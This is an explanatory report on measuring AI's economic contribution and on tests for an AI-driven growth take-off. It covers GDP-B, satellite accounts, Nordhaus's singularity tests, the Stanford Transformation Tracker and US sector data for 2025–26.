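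GDP leaves out the benefit people get from free chatbots because no sale takes place. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three co-authors proposed a supplementary measure, GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. To value a free service, they ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and they hold some participants to their answers. Someone who would accept no less than $40 gets a benefit of about $40 a month.

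Including Facebook would, by one estimate, have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth as measured by GDP-B. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson used a similar method to estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 beyond anything they paid for it, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. If the whole benefit appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

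Such figures are hard to add up. Someone might accept $10 to give up one chatbot while another is available, but want $100 to give up all of them. GDP-B also measures benefits to people rather than production, so its growth isn't comparable with the thresholds for transformative growth. Tap water is worth far more to people than they pay for it, and GDP leaves out that difference too. Brookings points to uncounted harms, such as lost privacy and a greater risk of cyberattack, which a full account would have to subtract from the benefits.

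### Separate accounts for AI

Several economists want statistical agencies to publish a satellite account for AI, which would regroup figures from the national accounts around that one subject. The BEA already produces such accounts for tourism and for the digital economy, which made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, urge agencies to start now, and their estimate of AI GDP is an early attempt at something similar.

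*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how the Bureau of Economic Analysis could estimate this contribution. Staff would start with tables that show who makes and buys thousands of products, choose the relevant categories, and estimate how much of each is AI. The tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category for AI alone. To separate AI chips from other chips, staff might have to use Nvidia's financial reports or buy data from a private firm. For software, they could count workers in related jobs, such as data scientists, though many of those people also do other work.

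They would also have to decide what to count as part of the AI sector. Including data centre construction, for example, would make the sector larger and probably make it grow faster during a building boom. An account that reported the parts separately would let readers choose which ones to include.

The bureau's director announced in June that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). These could show which industries produce AI and how quickly their output is growing. But a satellite account follows the same rules as GDP, so it would probably leave out Nvidia's overseas earnings unless the bureau changed how it recorded them. Measuring real growth would also require price indexes for AI products, which government agencies don't yet compile.

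Coyle and Poquiz want to go further and collect data on the tasks AI performs and the results it achieves. A hospital's statistics might then record whether AI helped the hospital treat more patients successfully, even if spending stayed the same. Brookings proposes an index of how intensively each sector uses generative AI, combining surveys with usage records from AI providers. Both could reveal changes in AI-using sectors that a satellite account of production would miss, though neither would replace GDP. New government surveys would take years to set up, so for now these measures will depend heavily on what data AI companies are willing to share.

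## Which tests have been proposed for detecting a take-off in growth?

Economists have proposed two main sets of tests, both for the United States. William Nordhaus proposed six tests and concluded that a take-off was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adapted three of them for its Transformation Tracker and added others. In July 2026 the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a take-off. But both indicators were only continuing old trends, and output and productivity were growing at normal rates.

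### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus calls a take-off a "singularity" and dates it from when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. He circulated the first version of his paper in 2015 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. The figures below come from the 2017 revision.

His model economy makes one product, which people can either consume or add to the capital stock. The two inputs are labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Each unit of capital becomes more productive every year, so effective capital grows for two reasons, more units and better ones:

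output growth = capital share × (growth in capital's quality + growth in its quantity) + labour share × growth in labour

What happens in the long run depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At 1 or below, growth never takes off. Above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and the formula becomes:

output growth = h + s × (output ÷ capital)

Here h is the yearly improvement in capital's quality and s is the fraction of output that people save. Output per unit of capital also rises at the rate h, so the growth rate rises every year without limit.

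Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80 percent. At that point effective capital has to grow by 25 percent a year (0.8 × 25 = 20), with 10 points coming from better capital and 15 from more of it. By year 80 wages were also growing by 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income was falling towards zero.

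### The six tests

| Sign of a take-off | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
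| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly from 1960 to 2012 | Failed |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up from 4.6 percent in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012 | Passed |
| Faster TFP growth outside information technology | No general acceleration after 2000 | Failed |

The first test matters most in theory, but its results are the least clear. Nordhaus compared the incomes of capital and labour with the amounts of each that businesses used. His simplest regression gives an elasticity of substitution of 1.08, which would eventually lead to a singularity. When he allows for technology that steadily favours one of the two inputs, the estimate falls to 0.66, which would not. The data are not sufficient to determine which assumption is right.

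He also looked at information capital separately. Between 1929 and 2015, information-processing equipment became cheaper and took up a larger share of all capital, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6. But for 2000 to 2015 the figure was only 0.7.

For the third test, Nordhaus counted all income except labour compensation as capital income. That includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, so he considers his estimate of the increase an upper bound. For the fifth, he used the combined share of information-processing equipment, software, research and other intellectual property in private fixed assets. The equipment's share fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012, so intellectual property accounted for the whole increase in the combined share.

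The sixth test checks whether statisticians have missed a take-off. If they underestimate improvements in the computers that airlines buy, airlines appear to carry more passengers with the same equipment, so their measured TFP rises. Hidden progress in computing should therefore show up as faster TFP growth among its users. Nordhaus found that TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 7.6 percent a year from 1987 to 2014, while TFP in every other industry grew by less than 3 percent a year. TFP growth sped up in some industries after 2000, but heavy users of information technology did no better as a group.

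This test doesn't cover the products that consumers buy, which amounted to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that missing 10 percent a year of progress in them would hide 0.025 percentage points of productivity growth. That appears to be a slip, since 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points. The corrected figure is a quarter of the TFP growth he measured for 2000–14, but still far too small to hide a take-off.

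### How Nordhaus dated the singularity

Nordhaus extended the two trends that had passed his tests. If capital's share of income starts at 40 percent and rises 0.47 points a year, it would take about 85 years to reach 80 percent. His own projection put the date at about 2100, plus or minus 20 years. He projected that the share of information capital would not reach 80 percent within a century.

The second projection depends heavily on how one extends the trend. Information capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 140 years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate as in 1960–2012, but in about 660 years if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points a year. The 80 percent threshold also only roughly applies here, because it comes from a simulation of capital's share of income, while this test measures information capital's share of the capital stock.

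Growth could also take off long before capital's share of income reached 80 percent. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital's share is only 55 percent when growth reaches 15 percent a year. It would have risen 15 points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. The speed at which capital's share rises may therefore be a better sign of a take-off than its level.

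### Can past data reveal a threshold?

In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter objected that once machine intelligence passes some threshold, it may improve itself extremely fast, an effect "almost by definition invisible in present data". An example from Nordhaus's own paper supports this. Reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. Data on the first change would reveal very little about the second.

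In Nordhaus's model, the threshold is an elasticity of 1. He keeps the elasticity constant, so an economy is either on course for a singularity from the start or will never have one. But Trammell and Patel argue that AI could raise the elasticity itself, according to Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. According to Coefficient Giving, a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. Past estimates of the elasticity can't rule that out.

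One reply is that the economy is unlikely to cross such a threshold all at once, because businesses automate some tasks long before others. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates very slowly for this reason, which would give observers years of gradual change to study. This reply depends on the tasks that are slow to automate continuing to hold back growth.

The tests can detect a take-off under way even if they can't predict one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models in which machines can do essentially all work, and found that full automation of production reliably raises growth and lowers labour's share of income. Some of the tests should therefore turn positive if that happens. Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard", and wrote in the published version of his paper that the tests could give early warning. His negative results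 are good evidence that no take-off had begun by about 2015, but they are weak evidence about 2050, and the date of 2100 deserves little weight.

In the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity and said that economic arguments of this kind would put the chance of one by 2100 below half. They still saw a meaningful chance of one soon.

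### What Stanford kept and what it dropped

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI Economic Indicators, which include the Transformation Tracker, in June 2026. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), also from the lab, explains how the tracker's 12 indicators were chosen. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and turned them into five indicators, three of them for information capital. The other seven cover output growth, labour productivity growth, real interest rates, energy consumption, electricity generation and two versions of the network-adjusted capital share.

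The lab dropped the elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It dropped the test for unmeasured productivity because nobody regularly publishes figures on growth that the official accounts leave out, though it plans to use its work on GDP-B for this test later. The third test it dropped was the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise in a take-off, while the lab expects it to fall eventually, partly because they measure capital differently.

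Nordhaus measured capital in efficiency units, so a machine that does twice as much counts as two machines. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital to output is proportional to the fifth power of capital's share of income. The ratio rises 32-fold as the share doubles from 40 to 80 percent. After that it can rise only about threefold more, however large output becomes, so its rise would slow just as growth exploded.

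The result is different if a machine counts as one machine however good it is. In the formula for an economy close to the singularity, output per unit of capital rises by 10 percent a year, so capital per unit of output halves about every seven years. This is the fall that the lab expects. (The same formula implies rising returns on capital, which is one reason the lab tracks real interest rates, although Nordhaus writes elsewhere in his paper that they would fall to zero.)

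Official statistics lie between these two measures because agencies adjust for some quality improvements and miss others. The measured ratio could rise or fall in a take-off, so the lab was right to leave it out.

### How the tracker rates each indicator

The lab compares recent data with what might have happened if each indicator had stayed near its level in 2010. It first converts shares to a scale with no upper or lower limit, so that a simulation can't produce a share above 100 percent. It then takes these steps:

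1. It fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019. It also estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last, since an unusually high year often follows another.
2. It uses this pattern to simulate many alternative histories and fits a new trend to each. The differences between these trends show how uncertain the original one is.
3. For each alternative history, it simulates the years after 2019. These futures fluctuate around the trend's level in 2010 and don't continue its slope.
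4. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulated futures.

A value at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence, and a value above the 20th but below the 80th is neutral. Values from the 80th percentile up to the 95th count as mild evidence, and values at the 95th or above count as strong evidence.

The third step has a large effect on the results. Suppose the fitted trend puts capital's share at 40 percent in 2010, rising by 0.2 points a year. If that trend continues, the share will be 43.2 percent in 2026. But the simulated shares for 2026 centre on 40 percent, and if 95 percent of them are below 42 percent, the lab will rate the actual share as strong evidence. If the lab had continued the slope to 2026, it would have expected a share of 43.2 percent and rated it neutral.

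The lab chose this rule because it considers a trend's persistence evidence in itself, and because the rule requires an indicator that was falling before 2020 to recover to a higher level to count as positive. Both reasons are defensible, since capital's share would have to keep rising for a long time to approach 100 percent. But a strong rating doesn't mean anything has changed since modern AI appeared.

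### The results for July 2026

| Indicator | Rating on 1 July 2026 | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Continues its upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continues its upward trend |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Recovering since the pandemic |
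| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively so |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its average |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
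| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last revised on 10 August, gives the results for May, when two indicators were strong, three mild and seven neutral. No indicator gave contradictory evidence, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. An earlier version of the tracker, then called the Takeoff Tracker, rated real interest rates neutral, but by July they had moved up to mild.

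The pattern of results is more informative than the totals. All three measures of information capital are positive, while all three measures of growth in output and productivity are neutral. We would expect this during an investment boom, when companies have bought a lot of equipment and software but the economy isn't yet producing much more with them. It would also fit the early part of an investment-led take-off.

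A high share of information equipment in business equipment does not necessarily mean that growth will take off. The share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s, which was not followed by a take-off.

### The network-adjusted capital share

Two of the neutral indicators test specifically whether machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. An industry's ordinary capital share doesn't measure this, because a chip factory might employ almost nobody but buy equipment from companies with thousands of workers.

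The network-adjusted capital share follows each dollar through the supply chain until it ends up as income for either workers or owners of capital. For any good:

adjusted share = capital's direct share + sum of (spending on each input × that input's adjusted share)

Suppose that of each dollar spent on chips, 40 cents goes to owners of capital, 30 cents goes to workers and 30 cents is spent on machines. Of each dollar spent on machines, 30 cents goes to owners, 50 cents goes to workers and 20 cents is spent on chips. The 30 cents that chipmakers spend on machines then gives owners another 9 cents and workers another 15, and the remaining 6 cents buys chips. Owners get 2.4 of those 6 cents, and the rounds continue in ever smaller amounts.

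Two equations give the total directly, where c is the adjusted share for chips and m the one for machines:

c = 0.40 + 0.30m

m = 0.30 + 0.20c

Substituting the second into the first gives 0.94c = 0.49, so c is about 52 percent and m about 40 percent. With hundreds of industries, there is one equation for each, and economists solve them together using input-output tables.

If chipmakers replace all their workers, and the 30 cents that used to pay wages goes to owners of capital, the adjusted share for chips rises to 84 percent. The other 16 cents of every dollar spent on chips goes to wages because machine makers still employ people.

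The share can reach 100 percent only if no step in the supply chain pays for labour. Chips and machines could then produce more chips and machines without any workers, and growth would be limited by how fast they could do so, as in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The lab tracks both the electronics share and the highest share in any sector, because production without labour might appear outside electronics first. Neither share is moving towards 100 percent.

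A share of 100 percent means self-reproduction only if the calculation includes the people who make long-lasting equipment and buildings, which input-output tables normally treat as investment rather than inputs. Otherwise, rented housing could score very highly even though people still build the houses, because most of the rent goes to the landlord.

Higher profits can also raise the share without any automation. Suppose the chipmakers in the original example raise their price from $1 to $1.50 and keep the extra money. Owners then receive 60 percent of the price directly, and if machine makers still spend 20 percent of their revenue on chips, the adjusted share for chips rises from 52 to 69 percent. An increase during a chip shortage would therefore need to be checked against employment and hours worked across the supply chain.

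### How much do six positive ratings prove?

Some positive ratings would occur by chance. If an indicator only fluctuated around its 2010 level, it would have a 5 percent chance of a strong rating, a 15 percent chance of a mild one and a 20 percent chance of a contradictory one. Twelve such indicators would produce an average of 0.6 strong, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory ratings. The actual ratings for July were 2 strong, 4 mild and 0 contradictory.

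If the indicators were independent, six or more of the 12 would be positive only about 2 percent of the time. But they overlap a great deal. Faster output growth with the same workers and equipment also raises labour productivity and TFP. More software raises two of the measures of information capital, and more electricity generation usually goes with more energy use. If the indicators behaved like six pairs of identical indicators, the chance of six or more positive ratings would be about 10 percent. The lab uses many indicators to avoid depending too much on any one, but because they overlap, they provide much less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

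A figure of 2 percent would be the chance of such a result if no indicator had moved from its 2010 level, not the probability that the economy is behaving normally. Some indicators were already rising before 2020, so rejecting the assumption of no change may show only that an old trend has continued.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. An indicator with a 5 percent chance of a strong rating in any one year has about a 23 percent chance of at least one in five years, if the years are independent. The lab updates its results monthly, but consecutive one-year averages share most of their data, so each new monthly rating adds far less risk of error than an independent test would. A rating that lasts for several years deserves more weight than one that has just changed.

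The growth indicators have the opposite problem, because ordinary fluctuations can hide a modest acceleration. If output growth averages 2.3 percent a year and typically varies by 1.5 points, the 80th percentile is about 3.6 percent and the 95th is about 4.8 percent. Growth of 15 percent would earn a strong rating almost immediately. An increase from 2.3 to 3.3 percent would be very important for an economy, but it could be rated neutral for years.

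Price changes can distort the measures of information capital, which value equipment at what it would cost to replace today. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. If computer prices rise 10 percent while other equipment prices stay the same, information equipment's share rises even without new purchases of computers.

### Other reasons for a rising capital share

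Capital's share of income is one of only two indicators rated strong, but it can rise for many reasons. Nordhaus cites research suggesting that much of the earlier increase may come from housing or measurement errors. Higher rents, for example, raise property owners' income without any automation. His estimates also show the share rising noticeably after 2000, long before companies could buy generative AI.

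Automation can also raise capital's share of income without a take-off in growth. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* presents a model in which all technological progress takes place in capital. The model can produce steady long-run growth, and it offers an explanation for both slow productivity growth and a falling labour share.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a production formula that shows how little output may change. Let I be the fraction of tasks that machines do, K effective capital and L effective labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

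output = 1 ÷ [(1 − I)² ÷ L + I² ÷ K]

Suppose K and L both equal 1. If machines do 40 percent of tasks, output is 1.92 and capital receives 31 percent of income. If they do 50 percent, output is 2.00 and capital receives 50 percent. Capital's share rises by 19 percentage points, but output rises by only 4 percent. Even unlimited capital could then at most double output, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

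A rise in capital's share would be much better evidence if TFP growth rose at the same time, especially in industries that use AI. Higher rents or larger profit margins among chipmakers could raise capital's share, but they wouldn't raise TFP growth. In the July results, capital's share was strong and TFP growth was neutral.

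## What do sector figures for 2025 and 2026 show?

US sector figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly fit an investment boom. Real output of chips and computers rose by more than 15 percent in a year, but manufacturing as a whole grew slowly, and electricity output rose by only 2 or 3 percent a year. National productivity growth was close to its post-war average. Productivity was growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI than elsewhere, but the gap had not clearly widened by mid-2026.

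### Chips and computers

US output of semiconductors and related components rose 16.5 percent in the year to November 2025, and output of computers rose 18.9 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025). Output of communications equipment fell 4.8 percent. Between February and July 2026, chip output rose 9 percent and computer output rose 3 percent, according to the August 2026 release. Those are annual rates of about 23 percent and 8 percent. The Federal Reserve revised its industrial figures in November 2026, so these rates have probably changed.

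These industries are too small to raise total industrial production much. Chips make up about 1.5 percent of US industrial production and computers 0.2 percent, so at their 2025 growth rates they together add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to its growth. The broader category of computers and electronic products grew 7.7 percent in the year to October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), but this understates their growth because more than half of the category is navigation, measuring and medical instruments. In July, output of those instruments was 6 percent higher than in 2017, while chip output was 92 percent higher.

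This growth is consistent with an investment boom, but it is only loosely linked to AI because foreign contractors make most of Nvidia's AI chips. American chip production could speed up for other reasons, or gain little from an AI boom. Growth of 16.5 percent also isn't exceptional for chipmakers. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the industry's total factor productivity (TFP) alone grew by 45 percent a year in the late 1990s. Part of the difference may come from the deflators, since the Federal Reserve constructs its own price indexes for chips and storage devices, and its output figures depend on how well those indexes account for changes in quality.

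### Data centres

Soto and colleagues recommend following data centres through three sets of figures, because each is incomplete. Capital spending by the largest technology firms includes a lot besides AI. Amazon is usually the biggest spender, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. These firms also lease more and more of their data centres, and their capital spending doesn't include those buildings.

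Data centre construction is an early sign, since companies need a building before they can install servers, but most of a data centre's value is in the equipment. Figures for investment in computers include the servers, but also ordinary office machines. Economists can estimate the AI part by extending the pre-2023 trend and counting only the investment above it.

Suppose computer investment was $100 billion in 2022 and $200 billion in 2025. If it would have grown by 5 percent a year without AI, AI accounts for $84 billion of the 2025 total; at 8 percent, it accounts for $74 billion. The gap between the two estimates widens every year, so this method becomes less reliable as the boom goes on.

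Soto and colleagues judged in July 2026 that the build-out was still growing rapidly. Business spending on equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, helped raise US growth in the second quarter, according to Batten's *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (2026). Imports grew at an annual rate of 12.5 percent, and trade subtracted 1.1 percentage points from growth. A boom built on foreign servers would raise both investment and imports, though the import figure covers all goods and services.

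Investment figures could also show that the boom is changing. If capital spending kept rising while construction levelled off, Soto and colleagues would suspect either shortages or a shift towards software and running costs.

### Why memory prices matter

Soto and colleagues measure the price of an AI chip's performance per trillion calculations a second and per gigabyte a second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Both prices have fallen steeply, but memory itself has become more expensive.

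Korean export prices are a good guide to the cost of memory. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. They also dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the faster kind that AI chips need. The Bank of Korea publishes export price indexes for DRAM and for semiconductors in general.

Rising memory prices can cancel out the savings from better processors. Suppose a $100,000 server contains $30,000 of memory and $70,000 of everything else. If better designs make everything else 30 percent cheaper while the price of memory doubles, an equally powerful server costs $49,000 plus $60,000, or $109,000, which is 9 percent more than before.

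A rise in memory prices can look like growth in output. New memory factories take years to build, so when orders jump, manufacturers can't produce much more, and buyers bid up the price. If revenue from memory doubles only because the price has doubled, the makers' revenue and profits would suggest explosive growth in an AI-producing sector even though its real output hasn't changed.

Better quality can also raise prices, since newer memory is faster and costs more per gigabyte. Tracking the price of an older type of memory that hasn't changed can help separate this effect from scarcity. If that price also rises, scarcity is the most likely explanation, because the quality is the same. Soto and colleagues suggest also checking whether chip production is rising along with investment. If it is, supply may be catching up.

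Their figures for AI chips are also limited because they track prices by each chip's release date. They show how much better new designs are but leave out later price changes, such as the rise in H100 rental prices that Patel pointed out. Falling prices for performance and rising prices for memory can both occur in an investment boom, and neither shows how much AI's users are gaining.

### Electricity

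Output of US electric utilities rose 2.3 percent during 2024, 3.0 percent during 2025, and 2.0 percent in the year to October 2026. At 2 percent a year, it would double in about 35 years. Binder's planner would double the output of utilities in 2.4 to 4.3 years.

Sector figures for short periods can be very misleading. Electricity output grew at an annual rate of 11.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, including a 4.7 percent jump in September, but then fell 4.2 percent in October. Weather probably explains much of this swing.

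The capacity of electric and gas utilities is growing faster than their output. The Federal Reserve estimates that capacity grew by an average of 3.75 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, compared with a long-run average of 2.25 percent, and expects growth of 4.5 percent in 2026. In 2025, utilities used 71.7 percent of their capacity, well below the long-run average of 84.1 percent. These figures fit an investment boom in which utilities prepare for data centres, but utilities may also be preparing for electric cars or replacing old plants with solar and wind farms, which can't run all the time.

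Slow growth in total electricity use could hide fast growth in demand from data centres. If data centres used 5 percent of electricity and their use grew by 20 percent a year, they would add one percentage point to total growth, which is half of the latest increase.

### Machinery, metals and construction

Machinery and metals have grown faster than manufacturing as a whole. This seems to match Binder's prediction, but the last column of the table, which combines the Federal Reserve's growth rates since the end of 2022, suggests a more ordinary explanation.

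| Real output | Change during 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 | End of 2022 to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 7.6% | 7.7% | 17% |
| Machinery | 3.7% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Primary metals | 3.5% | 4.8% | 3% |
| Fabricated metals | 2.6% | 2.7% | −1% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | −3.6% | 9.5% | 1% |
| Construction supplies | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Electric utilities | 3.0% | 2.0% | 8% |
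| All manufacturing | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1% |

Machinery output fell in 2023 and 2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had only just returned to its level at the end of 2022. This looks more like a recovery from a slump than the start of an industrial explosion.

All these figures predate the November revision, which made the recent recovery look weaker. Chinn (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* that manufacturing output had risen 2.6 percent since January 2025. The Federal Reserve now estimates that output of business equipment, which includes much of the machinery sector, rose only 4.5 percent between December 2022 and October 2026.

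Business equipment also shows that a sector can surge for reasons that have little to do with AI. Its output rose 10.7 percent during 2025, according to the earlier figures, mostly because output of aircraft and other transport equipment for businesses rose 41.3 percent. That output had fallen 18.4 percent in 2024, probably in large part because of a strike at Boeing. Output of information-processing equipment rose 5 percent in 2025.

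An industrial explosion would also require factories to expand and to use their existing equipment more. The Federal Reserve expects manufacturing capacity to grow by 1 percent in 2026, half its long-run average rate. In October, US industry used 76.8 percent of its capacity, below its long-run average of 79.4 percent.

Factories haven't become more productive either. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which is based on the revised output data, and shows changes over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Unit labour cost is what employers pay workers for each unit of output.

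| | Output | Hours worked | Labour productivity | Unit labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business outside farming | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Manufacturing | 0.8% | 0.9% | −0.1% | 5.2% |
| Durable goods | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Nondurable goods | −1.8% | −0.7% | −1.0% | 4.7% |

More than half of the growth in durable goods, which include machinery, metals, computers and chips, came from extra hours of work. This suggests that manufacturers were meeting higher demand, some of it from data centres, rather than replacing workers with machines. Manufacturing productivity has grown by just 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019.

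Construction figures are mixed. Spending on private factory construction fell by nearly 18 percent while investment in equipment surged, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (2026). Companies may be equipping factories they started during the subsidised building boom of the early 2020s. Factory construction would rise steeply under Binder's model, so the fall is evidence against the idea that heavy industry is starting to reproduce itself. Data centre construction has grown, but an ordinary AI investment boom could also explain that.

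US output of the equipment that connects data centres to the grid has been surprisingly weak. Production of transformers, motors, switchgear and similar products rose 1 percent between February and July 2026, and was still about 3 percent lower than in 2017. American buyers may be importing what they need, or US manufacturers may lack the capacity to make more.

US production figures group industrial robots with other machinery, so even a very large increase in robot production would be hard to see. If robots made up 1 percent of machinery output and their production doubled in a year, machinery output would grow by one extra percentage point. Most robots that American factories install are also imported. The machinery figures therefore provide very little information about robots, and a separate count of installations would be much more useful.

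### The industries most exposed to AI

Growth from the use of AI should appear first in software, finance and professional services, because AI can do much of the work in these sectors and firms there have adopted it most widely. To test this, Soto and colleagues divided 11 broad sectors into three groups.

| AI exposure | Sectors |
|---|---|
| High | Information; finance; professional and business services |
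| Medium | Wholesale; retail; manufacturing; education and health |
| Low | Utilities; construction; leisure and hospitality; transportation and warehousing |

Each sector's figure is its growth in real value added minus its growth in total hours (employment multiplied by average weekly hours).

Productivity grew faster in the more exposed sectors, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time. That steadiness matters more than the ranking, because software companies and banks had gained from computers long before generative AI. For example, productivity might have been growing by 2.5 percent a year in the high-exposure group and 0.5 percent in the low-exposure group. If AI then added a percentage point in the high-exposure group alone, the gap would widen from two points to three. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap as possible early evidence of gains from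 AI, but they hadn't found one by July 2026.

The test could easily miss a small effect. Although the share of firms using AI keeps rising, especially among large firms, surveys suggest that most use it only lightly. If workers used AI for a tenth of their hours and got a fifth more done in those hours, output would rise by 2 percent. Spread over three years, that is about 0.7 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. Workers may also save time on one task without the firm producing more, because other steps limit its output.

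Price cuts could also hide gains, because statisticians often calculate service output from revenue. Suppose a law firm uses AI to review contracts, cuts its fee by 20 percent and reviews as many contracts as before. If the price index doesn't reflect the cut, the firm's measured output falls by 20 percent, even though its clients get the same service for less.

A wider gap could also be misleading, because the information sector includes software publishers and cloud companies, which sell AI as well as use it. A boom in AI sales would raise their output and might raise the high group's productivity, even if banks and law firms had gained nothing. Finance and professional services provide a better test of the effects of using AI, although professional services also include computer consultants.

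In the first quarter of 2026, information and professional, scientific and technical services were among the largest contributors to US growth, while output in finance and insurance fell, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). A general gain from using AI should have helped finance as well, so the pattern looks slightly more like growth among sellers of software and AI, though the evidence isn't conclusive.

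One quarter is weak evidence, though. Output of private service industries grew at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent in that quarter, down from 5.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (tEDmag, *GDP increases in third quarter of 2025*), and a decline in AI's usefulness can't explain a slowdown that large within six months.

Jobs data might show an effect sooner. Many programmers work in professional and technical services rather than in the information sector, so Soto and colleagues recommend watching both. They cite early evidence that AI has slowed the hiring of young workers rather than caused layoffs. That would fit growth from using AI, but companies also tend to hire fewer young people when they are cautious about the economy.

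### Productivity and the labour share

US labour productivity outside farming rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised estimate. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. The 2.4 percent rise is well above the average of 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the averages of 2.3 percent since the end of 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

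Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (Korinek and colleagues put the labour share at 60 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable.) The share falls when productivity rises faster than real pay, a gap that Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) highlights. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 0.7 percent over the year. If businesses' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share fell by nearly one percentage point in a year.

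That would be about twice as fast as Nordhaus projected, but about a quarter as fast as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Automation could cause such a fall, but so could higher profits during a boom. Nonfinancial corporations earned 18.7 percent more profit per unit of output than a year earlier.

Those corporations also had the most striking productivity growth, 5.0 percent over the year. If growth at that rate lasted and spread to other businesses, it would be hard to explain without a major change in technology. However, statisticians calculate these companies' output from their incomes, including the earnings on Nvidia's foreign-made chips that GDP misses. Rising chip profits could therefore account for part of the increase.

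### Is AI behind the productivity figures?

Erik Brynjolfsson interprets the 2025 productivity figures as the start of AI's gains. This would fit his J-curve theory, in which gains come only after years of reorganisation. Other economists point to hiring cycles and the investment boom as explanations for the figures.

Output has grown much faster than employment. American employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that rising productivity could explain why hiring was so slow in a growing economy. Econbrowser notes that the gap between output and labour-market indicators remained after the autumn's data revisions. We would expect figures like these if AI allowed companies to grow without hiring.

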